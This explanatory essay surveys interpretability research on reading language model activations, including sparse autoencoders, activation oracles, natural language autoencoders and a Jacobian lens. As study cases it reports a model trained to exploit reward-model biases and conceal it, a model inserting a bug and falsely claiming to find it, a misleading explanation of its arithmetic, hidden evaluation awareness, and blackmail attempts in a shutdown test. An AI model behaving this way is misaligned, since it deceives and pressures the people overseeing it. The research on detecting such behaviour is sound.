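Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Researchers use them because the individual units of a network are hard to label. According to the superposition hypothesis, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises, a language model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features overlap and each unit takes part in many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to separate these features. It turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Its training penalises both inaccurate rebuilding and the use of too many nonzero numbers. Researchers then label each number by looking at which texts make it large.

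Suppose an activation had only two dimensions, and the autoencoder had learned three directions that researchers labelled "kettle" (1, 0), "water" (0, 1) and "tea" (1, 1). The activation (2, 2) is twice "kettle" plus twice "water", but it is also twice "tea". The autoencoder will represent it as "tea", because that uses one number instead of two. If the model had combined the concepts of kettle and water, the label would be wrong, even though the autoencoder rebuilt the activation perfectly.

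In 2024, researchers at Anthropic used this method on the company's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Chalmers, their largest autoencoder had 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at a time. One unit responded to text and pictures about the Golden Gate Bridge, though other bridges could activate it too. When the researchers amplified this unit, Claude kept talking about the Golden Gate Bridge. Claude itself was used to interpret the units, and just under half seemed interpretable.

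Another unit was active when Claude was being sycophantic. People can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, so this unit may mark a behavior rather than a thought. Even a correct label gives only a concept, such as "kill" or "humans". To get from concepts to a proposition, Chalmers suggests combining autoencoders with something like the tags that Feng and colleagues found, which link a person to the facts about them.

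### Models that answer questions about activations

Another approach, described in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen et al., 2025), is to train a language model to take in activations and answer questions about them in ordinary sentences. This model, called an oracle, starts as a copy of the model under study. Researchers give it a question and insert an activation where it would normally receive a word. They train it on questions whose answers they already know, and on predicting the words that came before or after the activation in the original text.

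In one of Karvonen and colleagues' tests, the oracle had to name a secret word that the model under study had learned to hint at but never state. In another, the oracle had to discover that extra training had made a model misaligned, meaning disposed to act against its developers' intentions.

A right answer doesn't always show that the oracle has found a thought. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could use the activation to reconstruct the text the model was reading and answer from that text alone. If the text was "Ana filled the kettle and took down the teapot", the oracle could answer that Ana wanted tea, even if the model had represented nothing about what she wanted.

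The wording of the question affects an oracle's answers too. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings could shift scores by 10 per cent in either direction. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently explained the model's answer with an irrelevant story about memorable brand names. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then asking again with the options reversed, in case the oracle tends to pick whichever comes last.

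An activation may represent a concept even if an oracle doesn't mention it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) is about oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words.

### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main method doesn't need a question. They call it a natural language autoencoder, and it works like this:

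1. A copy of the model under study, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of it, a few paragraphs long.
2. A shortened copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
3. Training adjusts both copies so that the rebuilt activation comes closer to the original.

The score is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the average squared distance of the real activations from their mean. Always guessing the mean would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders in the study scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

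This procedure does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable. In some early experiments, the verbaliser began producing garbled text while the score went up. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries, written by another version of Claude, of the text that led up to each activation. They also tested whether the descriptions contained a hidden code. Paraphrasing them, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

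A high score shows that a description identifies an activation, but not that it explains the activation. Similarly, a police description of a tall man in a red scarf may identify him in a crowd without explaining what he is doing there.

Even so, the descriptions have helped researchers discover things. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. One such message mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian even before that point, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the vodka to champagne. They suspected that some of its training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

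The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether this would change the model's behaviour. They asked for an odd number, but included a line of code in the model's instructions showing that even numbers earned a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt activations from the old and new versions, and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then gave odd numbers more often.

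This is good evidence that the reconstructor can turn "penalty" into activity that the model treats as a penalty. It is weaker evidence that the original description was true, since inserting one thought does not prove that its opposite was there before. Better evidence for the description is that, without the line about the reward, the model always gave an odd number.

### How much comes from the translating model

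A fluent sentence may reflect the verbaliser more than the activity it describes, just as a brain decoder's output may reflect its language model. The summaries used at the start of training had short paragraphs with bold headings, and the verbaliser kept that style throughout, so the style isn't evidence of how the model under study thinks.

The translator can supply facts as well as style. When the text was about Korean historical records, one description included the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a famous set of royal annals which was not in the text. Anyone who knew the period might have guessed it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general subject were right more often than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions for neighbouring words. The scores improved during training, but false claims remained about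 as common. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report extensions that reduce false claims, but find that long training can make the descriptions less useful for some auditing tasks.

These checks cover only claims about the text, which the researchers can read themselves. They don't measure how often the descriptions are wrong about what the model is thinking.

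One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' most impressive results raises the same problem. They studied a model that earlier researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. The model had then learned to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find out why the model behaved this way. The agent could succeed without seeing the training data when it used a natural language autoencoder, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

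But the verbaliser began as a copy of the same model, so it already had some knowledge of the invented study. When it described activity during a chocolate recipe as a case of known reward-model biases, it might have been drawing on that knowledge rather than on the activation. This may not matter to an auditor, who learns what the model knows either way, but it should matter a lot to an observer who wants to know what the model was thinking at that moment. She could test this by giving the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary model working on the same recipe. If the descriptions still mentioned the biases, that information would be coming from the verbaliser.

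### Words a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) put activations into words without a translating model. For each word in Claude's vocabulary, they find a direction in the activations that makes Claude more likely to say that word, now or later. They calculate how a small change at one layer would affect the final layer, from which Claude chooses its words, and average the result over a thousand texts. If a change made "spider" more likely in one text and less likely in others, the effects would tend to cancel out, leaving a direction that makes "spider" more likely in general. The method, called the Jacobian lens after the mathematical name for a table of such rates of change, gives a ranked list of words for any activation.

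In one test, Claude had to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. As it copied the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". The output itself contained no sign of the calculation.

Gurnee and colleagues then changed such states to see whether the model used them. Claude had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unspoken step like this, similar replacements produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in two versions of Claude and 54 per cent in a smaller one.

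Replacing the animal took effect earlier in the network than replacing the number. This suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number, and that the direction for "ant" does not already contain "6".

These directions account for less than a tenth of the variation in Claude's activations, but they have a large effect on what it reports. In another experiment, the researchers asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They divided the activity for a concept into a small part that lay along these directions and a much larger remainder. Replacing the small part with that of another item put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they replaced the remainder.

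Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They claim that some of Claude's representations serve several of the same functions, since Claude can report them, reason with them and, to some extent, call them up on request. They do not claim that Claude has the brain's architecture or that the lens finds everything. The lens may miss a well-practised process, so they would not rely on it alone to detect a dangerous plan.

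They also found that a word can appear in the lens without affecting Claude's response. When Claude read a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task was. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed Claude's answer when the task was to name the language, and made it answer Victor Hugo when the task was to name a famous author in that language. But when the task was to continue the passage, Claude still wrote in Spanish.

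The lens also has the problem that Chalmers described, because it gives words without showing how they fit together. When Claude read some search results that a tester had made up, the lens showed "fake". It showed "fake" again when another version of Claude, after failing to find a bug in some code, decided to insert one and claim to have found it. The model was probably recognising a deception in the first case and committing one in the second, but the observer has to learn that from the rest of the transcript.

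### Adding one way and describing another

If a model can answer questions, an observer could ask it what it is thinking. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 with its internal activity. One set of features estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed that its last digit was 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together these gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, Claude instead described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

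The false explanation was about how Claude had reached the answer, not what the answer was. People make similar mistakes. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but said they chose it for its quality. They still knew which pair they preferred. Likewise, Ana may know that she is thinking about the kettle without knowing what made her think of it.

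Later in 2025, Lindsey tested whether Claude could report a concept he had inserted into its activity. He recorded the activity that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it while Claude was doing something else. He told Claude that he might have inserted a thought and asked whether it noticed one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time, and it almost never reported an inserted thought when there was none. When the concept was text in capital letters, Claude mentioned loudness or shouting before writing anything else on the subject, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own words.

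In a related test, Lindsey put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into Claude's answer and asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually called it an accident. When he also inserted the concept of bread into its earlier activity, Claude more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it. This suggests that Claude's report depended partly on its earlier states, and that tampering with those states can make the report wrong.

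Gurnee and colleagues used a version of the first test. When they inserted the direction for "lightning" while Claude was reading the question, Claude reported lightning when it came to name the thought, but did not say the word earlier in its answer. It reported the inserted concept in most trials. They then disabled 1 per cent of the parts that carry information from one word to the next within the relevant layers, choosing those that best relayed the lens directions. The rate of correct reports fell from 54 to 9 per cent, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen parts did not lower it, so the reports depended on particular internal connections. But the experiment covers only concepts that Claude could already put into words, and the process in the addition case may never have been in that form.

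### When the report and the readout disagree

A readout from inside a model can still be wrong. If the model denies something that a readout suggests, the observer can look for a check that relies on neither, such as a second method with different weaknesses. In a test of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers asked for a sum and rigged the software tool that Claude used so that it gave 492 instead of 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The natural language autoencoder's output suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool. Another method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an answer, also indicated that Claude had relied more on its earlier result than on the tool's.

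It is harder to check whether a model believes it is being tested, because nobody can observe the belief directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed the circumstances to see whether the readout would change too. The readout's descriptions mentioned a test more often during tests than during ordinary use, and tended to do so less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Such descriptions appeared in more than 5 per cent of transcripts for 10 of 16 kinds of test, and in seven of those ten, Claude never said it was being tested. But readouts can also miss thoughts that a model reports. In a test about blackmail, Claude said it was being tested more often than the readout indicated, partly because the researchers had sampled only 50 words from each long response.

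Gurnee and colleagues intervened in a similar blackmail test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who is having an affair is about to shut it down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". Claude attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 of 180 after the researchers removed the directions for such words. This is strong evidence that those states affected what Claude did, whatever it said about them. It doesn't show that they were a belief that the situation was a test, since Claude might only have associated the scene with fiction.

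An intervention can therefore show that a report leaves out something that mattered. It can't always show which sentence the report should have contained.

### What removing these states does to talk about experience

Gurnee and colleagues study what philosophers call access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning, speech and action. They take no position on whether Claude feels anything or on how access consciousness relates to felt experience. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses from outside experts, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory behind much of the research. *J-Space*, a blog post that reproduces a small example on another model, concludes that the results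 do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to describe its stream of consciousness, it used the language of experience, and words such as "thinking" and "feeling" were prominent in the lens. When they suppressed the strongest lens directions, Claude still wrote fluently about its processing, but in a detached, mechanical way.

Without the directions, Claude's description of a person waiting by the phone for bad news also read more like a list of events. So although one would expect something like this change if the directions carried feelings, they seem to help Claude write about anyone's experience. A novelist needs the same ability to describe a pain she has never felt. Chalmers thinks a log of conscious states would be harder to make than a log of thoughts, because it might also require a scientific theory of how physical or computational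 states give rise to consciousness. A better translation of the activations would not provide that theory.
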